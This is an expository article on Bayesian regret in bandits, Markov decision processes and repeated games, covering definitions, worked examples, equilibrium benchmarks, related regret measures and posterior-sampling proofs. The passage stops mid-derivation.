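# Bayesian regret in sequential decisions and games: definition, assumptions and bounds

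## What Bayesian regret measures

Bayesian regret measures how much reward a learner loses by not knowing its environment. The learner acts over many rounds, collecting rewards and revising its beliefs. Its regret is the gap between the reward it earns and the reward that someone who knew the true environment from the start would have earned. The learner begins with a probability for each possible environment, and Bayesian regret is the expected gap averaged across environments, weighted by those probabilities. Researchers use it to judge algorithms for bandit problems and reinforcement learning and, with a different benchmark, learning in games.

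### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner has a fixed set of actions, called arms. In each round it chooses one arm and sees only that arm's reward. It therefore faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because trying a poorly understood arm may reveal that it is the best one but may also mean a lower reward in that round.

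In each round of a Markov decision process (MDP), the learner observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A bandit is an MDP with one state, so the learner's action does not affect its later options.

A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The value of a policy in state s, written $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the learner's expected total future reward if it starts in s and follows π forever. An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so the usual formulation multiplies a reward k rounds ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 in every round is then worth 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The optimal policy has the highest value in every state, written $V^{\star}(s)$.

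The learner does not know the rewards or the transition probabilities. Its prior assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible. As data arrive, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. It multiplies each environment's prior probability by the likelihood of the data under that environment, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, an arm might pay a prize either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal prior probability. If the first pull pays a prize, the probability of the 90% rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and if the second pull also pays, it rises to about 0.99.

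### The definition

For bandits, Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, add up over T rounds the difference between the reward of the truly best arm and the reward of the arm the learner pulled, and take the expectation of that sum. For MDPs, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Reason for Future, Act for Now*, a paper on agents built from language models, use values in place of single rewards:

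$$\mathfrak{R}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( V^{\star}(s_t) - V^{\pi_t}(s_t) \right)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state in round t, $\pi_t$ is the learner's policy in that round, and the true environment determines both values.

The expectation averages over the environment, which is drawn from the prior, and over the rewards and state transitions within it. It also averages over the learner's policy, which is random because it depends on the history so far and because some algorithms randomize deliberately. Posterior sampling, for instance, draws one environment from the posterior and acts optimally for it. Fixing the true environment and averaging over everything else gives the frequentist regret in that environment.

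Each term in the MDP formula is the gap in discounted long-run value between following the optimal policy and following $\pi_t$ forever, even if the learner drops $\pi_t$ a round later. This gap can be much larger than the reward lost in that round.

The formula also compares the learner's policy with the optimal one only at the states the learner reaches. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 each round the learner stays, and its only exit leads to a room that gives no reward and from which the learner cannot return. With γ at 0.9, a learner whose first policy is to leave has a regret of 10 in that round. Every later term is zero, because even the optimal policy earns nothing in the second room. Over 1,000 rounds the learner forgoes about 1,000 units of reward, but its total regret by this definition is still 10.

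### A worked example

In a bandit with two arms, the known arm gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The unknown arm gives either 0.9 every time or 0.1 every time, and the prior gives each case probability one half. Someone who knew which case was true would pull the unknown arm in the first case and the known arm in the second, and would average 0.7 a round over the prior.

A learner that always pulls the known arm loses 0.4 a round in the good case and nothing in the bad case, an average of 0.2 a round. A learner that tries the unknown arm once finds out which case it is in. It then stays with that arm in the good case, having lost nothing, or switches back permanently in the bad case, having lost 0.4 once.

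| Strategy over T rounds | Regret in the good case | Regret in the bad case | Bayesian regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull the known arm | 0.4T | 0 | 0.2T | 0.4T |
| Always pull the unknown arm | 0 | 0.4T | 0.2T | 0.4T |
| Try the unknown arm once, then keep the better arm | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

No strategy has Bayesian regret below 0.2 here. In the first round, both arms have an expected reward of 0.5 and the informed benchmark has 0.7, so the learner gives up 0.2 whichever arm it pulls. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) calls this floor the minimum Bayesian regret, the lowest that any policy can achieve under a given prior.

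*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) splits the Bayesian regret of any policy into two parts: the Bayesian regret of the best policy under the prior, which is unavoidable, and the policy's shortfall from that best policy, which is avoidable. Over 100 rounds, always pulling the known arm has a Bayesian regret of 20, of which 0.2 is due to ignorance and 19.8 to a poor strategy. It follows that the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret also has the highest expected reward under the prior. Dynamic programming could find this policy in principle, but Russo and Van Roy note that the computation is intractable for the problem classes of practical interest. The literature therefore consists mostly of upper bounds for simpler algorithms.

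The table counts reward round by round, as in the bandit definition. Under the value formula with γ = 0.9, every entry is ten times larger. A single trial then has a Bayesian regret of 2, because the formula calculates the value of the policy "pull the unknown arm" as if the learner would follow it forever.

### Bayesian and worst-case regret

Worst-case regret is the largest expected shortfall over all environments in a class, so it uses no prior. For the single trial in the example, it is 0.4. The idea is older than the bandit literature. According to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), the statistician Abraham Wald concentrated on two criteria, the best guaranteed outcome (maximin) and the best average outcome under a subjective prior, and Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951.

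The criteria lead to different strategies for the two arms. A maximin learner never explores. It always plays the known arm, which guarantees 0.5T in total, because a single trial of the other arm might bring in 0.4 less. A minimax-regret learner avoids this strategy over any long run, because the strategy's worst-case regret grows as 0.4T.

A bound on worst-case regret is also a bound on Bayesian regret for every prior over the same class of environments, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. A bound on Bayesian regret also limits the regret in a single environment, but the limit is looser for less probable environments. Since expected regret is never negative, an environment with prior probability p can have regret of at most the Bayesian regret divided by p. In the example, this gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is exactly the regret in the bad case. For an environment with prior probability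 of one in a thousand, the same Bayesian regret of 0.2 would allow a regret of 200. When the prior is continuous, each environment has probability zero, so the bound limits regret only over most of the prior probability. For example, at most a tenth of the prior probability can lie on environments whose regret is ten or more times the average.

Bayesian regret also needs a prior whose probabilities sum to one. *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023) points out that "non-informative" priors often don't meet this requirement for some common reward distributions, such as the Gaussian, which leaves Bayesian regret undefined.

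*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) notes that, under mild technical conditions, the lowest achievable worst-case regret equals the minimum Bayesian regret under the least favorable (worst possible) prior. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) derives a version of this result from von Neumann's minimax theorem by treating the problem as a game between an experimenter who picks the policy and an opponent who picks the environment.

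The two-arm example is small enough to check this by hand. Let w be the prior probability of the good case. Trying the unknown arm at once has Bayesian regret 0.4(1−w), never trying it has 0.4Tw, and trying it later is worse than trying it at once. The lowest achievable Bayesian regret is therefore the smaller of these two values. It is largest when they are equal, at w = 1/(T+1), where it is 0.4T/(T+1).

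A learner without a prior can randomize, trying the unknown arm in the first round with probability T/(T+1) and otherwise never trying it. Its expected regret is 0.4T/(T+1) in both the good case and the bad case, so its worst-case regret equals the figure for the least favorable prior. For ten rounds that is about 0.36, slightly better than the 0.4 from trying the arm with certainty in the first round. *Optimal Control with Learning on the Fly* (2022) proves that a strategy is optimal in the worst case if it is optimal under some prior and has the same regret in every environment, so no strategy has lower worst-case regret than this one.

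This equivalence lets theorists prove that a good worst-case algorithm exists by solving the Bayesian problem, which is sometimes easier. But a Bayesian bound for one algorithm under one convenient prior is not a worst-case guarantee for that algorithm.

### Why a sublinear bound counts as learning

A bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Liu and colleagues use this as their criterion for a sample-efficient agent. Under a sublinear bound, the limit on average loss per round falls towards zero as T grows. Always pulling the known arm has a regret of 0.2T, so the average loss stays at 0.2 a round however many rounds are played. A single trial has a total regret of 0.2, so the average loss is 0.02 a round over ten rounds and 0.002 over a hundred. Many published bounds grow in proportion to the square root of T. With a constant of 1, such a bound limits the average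 loss to 0.1 a round over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000.

When Bayesian regret is sublinear, the average reward lost per round shrinks, but the learner may remain uncertain about what some arms pay. It has to learn only what it needs to choose well. For example, if the unknown arm could pay only 0.4 or 0.1, never more than the known arm, a learner that never tried the unknown arm would have zero regret and would never find out which amount it pays.

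The criterion also concerns the long run. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret in a bandit over T rounds cannot exceed T, so a bound of 100√T is uninformative until T passes 10,000. However, a sublinear bound on Bayesian regret implies a bound with the same rate in T for any individual environment with fixed prior probability p > 0, because regret in that environment is at most the Bayesian bound divided by p.

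### Where the term comes from

James Hannan's 1957 paper was titled "Approximation to Bayes risk in repeated play", according to the references in *Infinitely repeated matrix games for which pure strategies suffice* (Baum, Ferguson and Katz, 1963). An often-repeated story nevertheless dates the name "Bayesian regret" to that year. In *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered*, a New York Times article about duplicated research, Kolata (2006) reported that a statistician named James Hanna had called his theorem "Bayesian Regret", and that David Blackwell had reached it earlier under the name "Controlled Random Walks". The article got the title wrong and also misspelled Hannan's name, as Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) point out in *A Conversation with James Hannan*. It was right that Blackwell came first, since the 1963 references place his paper at the 1954 International Congress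 of Mathematicians.

Hannan's concept is also different. He studied a player who plays the same game repeatedly and sees the opponent's past moves. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi call his measure "modified regret", which is the player's average loss minus the loss from the best single reply to the opponent's whole record of play. The term "Bayes" is used because a best reply to the frequencies in that record has the same form as a Bayesian decision with those frequencies as the prior. There is no prior over possible environments. This quantity is now called external regret.

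External regret can be larger or smaller than Bayesian regret. In the game of matching pennies, one player tries to guess whether the other will show heads or tails. Suppose the opponent flips a fair coin 100 times. Every way of guessing wins 50 rounds on average, even for someone who knows the coin is fair, so the guesser's Bayesian regret is zero. But always guessing the side that came up more often would have won about 54 rounds on average, so the guesser's external regret is about 4. Now suppose the opponent alternates between heads and tails. Either constant guess wins 50 rounds, so a player who also wins 50 has no external regret, but someone who knew the pattern would have won all 100, so the player's Bayesian regret is 50.

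Alternation also shows why Hannan needed randomness. A player who always replies to the opponent's more frequent past move can lose every round to an alternating opponent, if ties break the wrong way. Li's thesis on repeated games notes that this rule fails against some sequences of moves, and that Hannan's strategy replies instead to a randomly perturbed record of past moves. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, call a strategy Hannan-consistent if it guarantees a long-run average payoff as large as that of the best reply to the others' empirical play. Hannan's result had by then been rediscovered many times. Kolata's article reports that Rakesh Vohra and Dean Foster learned that others had made their discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s.

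Bayesian regret in the sense used here comes from a different line of work, on posterior sampling. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933, and academics largely ignored it until experiments in 2010 and 2011 showed it outperforming the leading methods. Theorists then sought guarantees for it, and several early results bounded its frequentist regret for one fixed uninformative prior. Russo and Van Roy wanted to allow any prior, so they averaged regret over the prior, a measure they say is commonly called Bayesian regret or Bayes risk. *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* credits their 2014 work with the framework behind most later Bayesian analyses.

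### Games and equilibria

In a game, each player's reward depends on the other players' actions as well as its own. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise its expected reward by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Against an opponent who does this, heads and tails have the same expected reward, so neither player can gain by switching.

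Players often lack information about each other. John Harsanyi showed in 1967 and 1968 how to analyze such situations as Bayesian games, in which each player has a private type and a prior describes how likely the types are. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player does the best it can given its own type, the other players' strategies, and its beliefs about their types.

Suppose a firm is considering entering a market. It gains 1 if the incumbent tolerates it and loses 2 if the incumbent starts a price war. A tough incumbent prefers a price war, and a soft one prefers to tolerate the firm. If the firm believes the incumbent is tough with probability p, its expected payoff from entering is (1−p) − 2p = 1 − 3p. In equilibrium, each type of incumbent does what it prefers, and the firm enters when p is below one third.

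Harsanyi's theory describes how players act on the beliefs they have. Regret applies when the game repeats and players learn from what they see. In many models, the payoffs are among the things they learn. Regret is harder to measure here than in a bandit because the value of knowing the true payoffs depends on how the other players act, and they may be learning too. The usual benchmark is what the player would earn at an equilibrium of the true game.

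## The equilibrium benchmark in games

In a game, the benchmark for player i is $V_i^{\star}(s)$, the value that player i gets from state s when every player follows a chosen equilibrium of the true game. Player i's regret is the expected total shortfall from it:

$$R_i(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V_i^{\star}(s_t) - V_i^{\pi_t}(s_t)\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the joint policy, the list of all players' policies in round t. The formula looks like the one for a single learner, but both values now depend on what the other players do. In an MDP, $V^{\star}$ is the most that any policy can achieve, so no term in the sum is negative. But in a game, players can earn more than the equilibrium value, either together or at each other's expense, which makes their regret negative.

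### Three forms of the definition

Most of this work concerns Markov games, in which the players' joint action determines both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. The definition has three common forms. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides play into K episodes of H steps and compares total rewards per episode. *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar, 2021) covers a game that never ends. Its benchmark is J(θ), the highest long-run average reward per round that the learner can guarantee when the transition probabilities are θ. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on teams of language models, uses discounted values under a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

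| Form | Benchmark | What is subtracted from it | What the expectation averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic zero-sum (Yueh and colleagues) | Equilibrium reward for a whole episode | Expected reward of the policies used in that episode | The prior over games and the policies that the players' algorithms select |
| Long-run average (Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues) | J(θ) in every round | Reward received in that round | The prior over transition probabilities, the algorithm's randomness and the state transitions |
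| Discounted (Xie and colleagues) | Discounted value at a Bayesian Nash equilibrium | Discounted value of the current joint policy | The state transitions and the players' policies |

Past mistakes affect regret differently in each form. In the episodic form, each episode starts afresh from the same distribution of initial states, so after a mistake the learner loses at most the rewards from the rest of that episode. Long-run regret subtracts the rewards that the learner actually received, so a learner that walks through a one-way door into a room without rewards adds to its regret in every later round, whereas the loss enters the discounted form only once. For this reason, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues have to assume that, whatever fixed policy the opponent follows, the learner has a policy that takes it from any state to any other within D expected steps. Otherwise, the opponent could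 lock the learner into a bad state before the learner knew enough to avoid it.

The long-run form also takes the largest value over all the opponent's strategies, outside the expectation over the prior. The opponent's strategy may depend on the whole history of states and actions, but it must be the same for every game that the prior allows. The definition therefore excludes an opponent who knows the true game from the start.

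The discounted form has no prior over games, so one would also have to average it over such a prior to get Bayesian regret in the sense of the previous section. In the equilibrium that Xie and colleagues use, "Bayesian" refers to the players' beliefs about each other, and a player's type is its own history of actions and observations. *On the Equilibrium Elicitation of Markov Games Through Information Design* (2021) defines a similar equilibrium for Markov games in which each player receives new private information every period.

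### What the measure misses

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, and the benchmark is 1.

Two players who always cooperate each have a regret of 1 − 3 = −2 per round. Over 100 rounds, each player's regret is −200, which satisfies any sublinear upper bound. Yet mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its reward from 3 to 5 by defecting.

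Regret can also be zero when a player is easy to exploit. In matching pennies, suppose the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so the equilibrium value is 0.5 for each player. A guesser who always says heads against an opponent who alternates between heads and tails wins every second round, averages 0.5, and has zero regret. If the opponent noticed the habit and showed tails every time, the guesser's regret would rise by 0.5 per round.

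Averaging over a prior can hide losses too, because negative regret in one game can cancel positive regret in another. An example from O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, shows how. The learner picks a column, the opponent picks a row, and the opponent pays the learner the amount in the table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | r | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −1 |

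The learner knows only that r is 1 or −1, with equal probability. If r is 1, the learner plays column 1 and the opponent plays row 2 in equilibrium, and the value to the learner is 0. If r is −1, each player chooses between their two actions with equal probability, and the value is −1/2. A learner that uses posterior sampling draws a value of r from its posterior and plays the equilibrium strategy for that value. It picks column 1 if it draws 1, and picks either column with equal probability if it draws −1.

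Suppose the opponent always picks row 2. The learner then never finds out r, so it keeps choosing column 2 a quarter of the time and averages −1/4 a round. Its regret is 1/4 a round if r is 1 and −1/4 a round if r is −1, so its Bayesian regret is zero. But when r is 1, its regret keeps growing at that rate, and O'Donoghue and colleagues use this case to show that posterior sampling can have linear regret against an opponent who knows r.

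Such an informed opponent could do better across both games by playing its rows with equal probability when r is −1. The learner then earns that game's value, −1/2, whatever it plays, so it has no negative regret to offset its losses in the other game. The Bayesian regret becomes 1/8 per round.

For a single learner, regret in an environment with prior probability p is at most the Bayesian regret divided by p, provided regret is never negative. This bound also fails in the example, where each game has probability one half and the Bayesian regret against the uninformed opponent is zero, but regret in one game grows without limit.

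### Regrets in a constant-sum game add up to zero

Suppose the players' rewards add up to the same constant c in every round, whatever they do. Then their discounted values add up to c/(1−γ) under any joint policy, including the equilibrium:

$$\sum_i V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k c\right] = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every } \pi,$$

$$\text{so}\quad \sum_i R_i(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{c}{1-\gamma}-\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right)\right] = 0.$$

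The same argument works for episodes with cH in place of c/(1−γ), and for long-run averages with c in its place. Yueh and colleagues point out that in two-player zero-sum games, one player's regret is the negative of the other's.

The proof makes no assumption about how the players choose their policies, so their total regret is zero whether they learn well, act at random or never change their policies. In a constant-sum game, a bound on the players' total regret therefore holds for every algorithm and cannot be used to distinguish a good one from a bad one. This matters because some papers, including the one by Xie and colleagues, add up the regrets of all the players.

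In other games the players' total regret can vary. In the prisoner's dilemma it is −4 a round when both players cooperate, −3 when only one does, and 0 when both defect. The total is never negative if the benchmark equilibrium gives the players the largest total reward possible. This holds for a team whose members all receive the same reward, when the benchmark is the best joint policy. The team then resembles a single learner in an MDP, and its total regret measures how much reward it loses by not knowing the environment.

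### One-sided and two-sided bounds

Suppose an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most B in a two-player zero-sum game, and both players use it, which is called self-play. Player 1's regret R is at most B. Player 2's regret is −R, which is also at most B, so the absolute value of R is at most B. Yueh and colleagues prove such a bound for posterior sampling in self-play, and a one-sided bound for when only player 1 uses it.

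No similar lower limit can hold against an arbitrary opponent, because the opponent may play badly. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who never plays rock. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the equilibrium value is zero. The other player can play rock a third of the time and scissors the rest, which scores 1/3 a round on average against both paper and scissors. That player's regret relative to the equilibrium value is then −1/3 a round.

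If B is sublinear, the one-sided bound shows that the learner's average reward will not stay far below the value of the game, and the two-sided bound shows that it approaches the value. Neither bound shows that the policies approach an equilibrium. For example, if both players of rock-paper-scissors always play rock, every round is a tie and both have zero regret, although either could win every round by switching to paper.

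The two-sided bound also limits the absolute value of the expected regret, which is weaker than limiting the expected absolute value of the regret. If player 1 won heavily in half of the games under the prior and lost equally heavily in the other half, its expected regret would be zero.

A one-sided bound is more informative about the learner's policies if it covers an opponent who knows the game and plays the best reply in every round. Against that opponent, the learner earns only what its current policy guarantees, so a sublinear bound implies that the guaranteed amount approaches the value of the game on average. Maiti and colleagues allow such an opponent, who may know the payoffs and the learner's current mixed strategy. In the Bayesian theorems of Yueh and colleagues and of Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, the opponent responds only to the history of play and may not know enough to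 find the best reply.

### Comparison with external regret

In a two-player zero-sum game, external regret, the shortfall from the best fixed strategy in hindsight, is at least as large as regret against the equilibrium value. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, derive this from a chain of inequalities. Let μ* be the learner's equilibrium policy and $\nu^k$ the opponent's policy in episode k. Then

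$$\max_{\mu} V^{\mu,\nu^k} \;\ge\; V^{\mu^{\star},\nu^k} \;\ge\; V^{\star}.$$

The second inequality holds because an equilibrium policy μ* earns at least the value of the game in every episode, against any opponent. The best fixed policy in hindsight earns at least as much as μ* in total over the episodes, so a bound on external regret is also a bound on regret against the value.

The stronger measure can be too demanding. Tian and colleagues study games in which the learner sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions, a setting that later papers call uninformed. They build a game that works like a combination lock. The learner makes H choices between two actions and earns the high reward only if all of them match a fixed secret code. The opponent scrambles the path through the states in every episode, so the learner cannot tell along the way whether its choices are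 right. It has to guess the whole code, which is as hard as finding the best of $2^H$ bandit arms.

Tian and colleagues prove that external regret in this setting is at least of order $\min\{\sqrt{2^H K}, K\}$. With 20 steps, the code has about a million possible values, and regret grows in proportion to $K$ until there have been roughly a million episodes. But their algorithm achieves regret of order $K^{2/3}$ against the equilibrium value, ignoring logarithmic factors.

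Maiti and colleagues argue that external regret is also a poor measure of what a competitor wants. They show that in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can force a learner with low external regret to have external regret of order √T, but the opponent gives up winnings proportional to T in the process. They compare this to a firm that makes its rival look bad in hindsight by ceding three quarters of a market the two could have split evenly. They prefer the value of the game as a baseline because it is fixed, while the best strategy in hindsight changes with the opponent's behavior.

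This baseline gives the learner no incentive to exploit a weak opponent. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure between regret against the ordinary value and external regret, called empirical Nash-value regret. It uses the value the game would have if, at each state, the opponent could choose only among the policies it actually used there during the K episodes. Restricting the opponent cannot lower the learner's value, so the new regret is at least as large as regret against the ordinary value. When the opponent never changes its policy, the new regret equals external regret.

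Rock-paper-scissors again shows the difference. Suppose the opponent plays paper in half of the rounds and scissors in the other half.

| Benchmark | Strategy that earns it | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium value | Each action a third of the time | 0 |
| Empirical Nash value | Rock 1/3, scissors 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Best fixed strategy in hindsight | Always scissors | 1/2 |

A learner that breaks even over 60 rounds has a regret of 0, 20 or 30, depending on the benchmark. The benchmark that gives 20 is lower than the best fixed strategy, which gives 30, because it guards against each of the opponent's policies separately, regardless of how often the opponent used them.

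The algorithm in this paper has regret of order √K when the opponent's policy is fixed and $K^{2/3}$ in the worst case. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order √K against any opponent, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound is $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, where S is the number of states and A the number of the learner's actions. This algorithm is not computationally efficient, because it keeps a weight for each of a very large number of candidate value tables. Both results hold with high probability in each game and need no prior.

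### Which guarantees imply convergence

To show that play approaches an equilibrium, a measure has to count what players could gain by changing their strategies. For two-player zero-sum games, the standard choice is the duality gap. With payoff table A and mixed strategies x and y, Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, define it as

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x,y) = \max_{x'} x'^{\top} A y - \min_{y'} x^{\top} A y'.$$

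The gap is the sum of what each player would gain by switching to its best reply. It is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. If the sum of the gaps over T rounds is sublinear in T, the average gap tends to zero. Because the gap is convex, the gap of the players' averaged strategies is no larger than this average, so the averaged strategies converge to equilibrium. In each round, neither player's expected payoff differs from the value by more than the gap, so a sublinear sum also keeps regret against the value sublinear in both directions.

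External regret gives a weaker form of convergence. When the two players' external regrets are added, the rewards they received cancel out because one player's gain is the other's loss, and the sum equals T times the gap of the averaged strategies. If both external regrets are sublinear, the averaged strategies therefore converge to equilibrium, but the strategies used in individual rounds may not. Abe and colleagues note that the sum of the round-by-round gaps is at least as large as the sum of the external regrets, which makes it the more demanding measure.

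In games with more than two players or without a constant sum, low external regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions, possibly correlated across players, from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) proves the corresponding result for games with private types. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) extends external regret to Markov games by measuring it separately at each state and step.

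Players who meet the stronger condition of low swap regret converge to a correlated equilibrium, in which they would not want to deviate even after learning which action the distribution assigns to them. Swap regret compares what a player earned with what it would have earned by consistently replacing one action with another, such as playing B every time it played A. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (2023) gives the first efficient algorithm with low swap regret in Bayesian games.

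For Nash equilibrium in general games, researchers use a measure based on the best unilateral deviation. Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, define Nash regret over K episodes as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_i\left(\max_{\mu} V_i^{\mu,\pi^k_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi^k}\right),$$

where $\pi^k_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except player i. Each term is the largest gain that any one player could make by changing only its own policy. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games*, use the same idea for discounted Markov games but divide the sum by the number of rounds. The name is ambiguous, because Maiti and colleagues use "Nash regret" for the shortfall from the value of the game.

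If this sum is sublinear, its average term tends to zero, so at least one of the joint policies must be close to a Nash equilibrium. Cui and colleagues call this best-iterate convergence. The argument does not identify the episode in which this happens, or show that the last or average policy is close to equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, adding the players' gains instead of taking the largest gives the duality gap.

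The next table applies the measures to two cases in which play never changes. In both cases the players are far from an equilibrium.

| Measure | Both always cooperate (prisoner's dilemma) | Both always play rock | What a sublinear bound implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret against the equilibrium value | −2 a round each | 0 | No convergence to equilibrium |
| External regret | 2 a round each | 1 a round each | If it holds for all players, average play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium; in two-player zero-sum games, averaged strategies converge to Nash |
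| Duality gap | Not defined | 2 a round | Averaged strategies converge to Nash |
| Best unilateral deviation | 2 a round | 1 a round | At least one joint policy is close to Nash |

### Choosing among equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same value, so the benchmark is unique. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that if each player takes its strategy from a different equilibrium, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. In other games, neither property is guaranteed.

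Suppose two players each choose A or B. Both get 2 if they choose A, both get 1 if they choose B, and both get nothing if their choices differ. The game has three equilibria: both choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability one third, which gives an average reward of 2/3. If both players always choose B, each has a regret per round of 1, 0 or −1/3 against these equilibria, respectively. Their external regret is zero, since B is the best reply to B. External regret is therefore smaller than regret against the first equilibrium, which cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. If one player aims for the first equilibrium and the other for the second, both get nothing.

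Letting each player use its favorite equilibrium as its benchmark does not help. If the rewards are instead such that A gives the first player 2 and the second player 1, and B does the reverse, each player's benchmark is 2. The benchmarks total 4, but no outcome gives the players more than 3 in total, so their combined regret must grow by at least 1 a round, however well they learn. The benchmark has to be a single equilibrium for all players, and a Bayesian definition needs a rule that selects one for every game the prior allows. Proving that an equilibrium exists, as Xie and colleagues do, does not provide this rule.

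The selected equilibrium may also be a poor outcome. Two players who always defect in the prisoner's dilemma have zero regret, although each earns 1 per round and would earn 3 if both cooperated. The benchmark changes if the game repeats and policies may depend on past moves. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Cooperating is worth 3/(1−γ), while defecting is worth 5 + γ/(1−γ), so cooperation is an equilibrium when γ is at least one half. Against this benchmark, cooperation has zero regret, and permanent mutual defection earns each player 2 less per round.

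External regret does not solve this problem, since defection is the better action in every round and mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. In some other classes of games, coarse correlated equilibria come close to the highest possible total welfare. Hartline and colleagues show that a common method of proving this for games with public information also works for the same games with private information.

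Even a well-chosen Nash equilibrium may be impractical to compute. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) notes that computing one is intractable even in one-round general-sum games, and that most work on general-sum Markov games aims for correlated or coarse correlated equilibria, or for low regret against an arbitrary opponent. *Provably Efficient Information-Directed Sampling Algorithms for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves Bayesian regret bounds for both Nash and coarse correlated equilibria. Cui and colleagues instead restrict the class of games to congestion games, such as drivers choosing among shared roads. In these games, a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its own action, and a simple algorithm that changes one player's action at a time finds an approximate Nash equilibrium.

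## How the bounds are proved

Most Bayesian regret bounds for games adapt proofs written for a single learner, whose benchmark is the best action in the true environment. The difficulty in all of these proofs is that regret depends on what the best action would have earned, but the learner may have tried that action rarely or never, so it may know little about the benchmark. Theorists handle this in two main ways. For posterior sampling, they can replace the unknown benchmark with a quantity that the learner's history determines. More generally, they can compare each round's regret with the information gained in that round about which action is best.

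### Posterior sampling and its identity

In each round of a bandit problem, posterior sampling takes three steps:

1. It draws one environment $\hat\theta_t$ from the current posterior.
2. It plays the action $A_t$ that would be best if $\hat\theta_t$ were the true environment.
3. It observes the reward and updates the posterior with Bayes' rule.

The posterior is the distribution of the true environment θ given the history. Posterior sampling draws $\hat\theta_t$ from the posterior, so $\hat\theta_t$ and θ have the same distribution given the history. The same rule maps $\hat\theta_t$ to $A_t$ and θ to the best action $A^{\star}$, so these actions also have the same distribution given the history. Posterior sampling therefore plays each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one, which is why it is also called probability matching.

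Now let $U_t(a)$ be any score for action a that depends only on the history, and let $\mathbb{E}_t$ be the expectation given the history before round t. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_t[U_t(A_t)] = \mathbb{E}_t[U_t(A^{\star})].$$

For example, suppose that arm 1 is best with posterior probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.3, and that their scores are 0.8 and 0.9. The expected score of the arm that the learner plays is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83, and so is the expected score of the best arm. These averages are equal even though the learner plays the wrong arm 42% of the time. The identity holds only if the true environment is drawn from the learner's prior and the learner samples from the exact posterior.

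Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, use the identity to remove the unknown best arm from the regret. Let f(a) be the true mean reward of arm a. Adding $U_t(A_t)$ and subtracting $U_t(A^{\star})$ changes nothing on average, so

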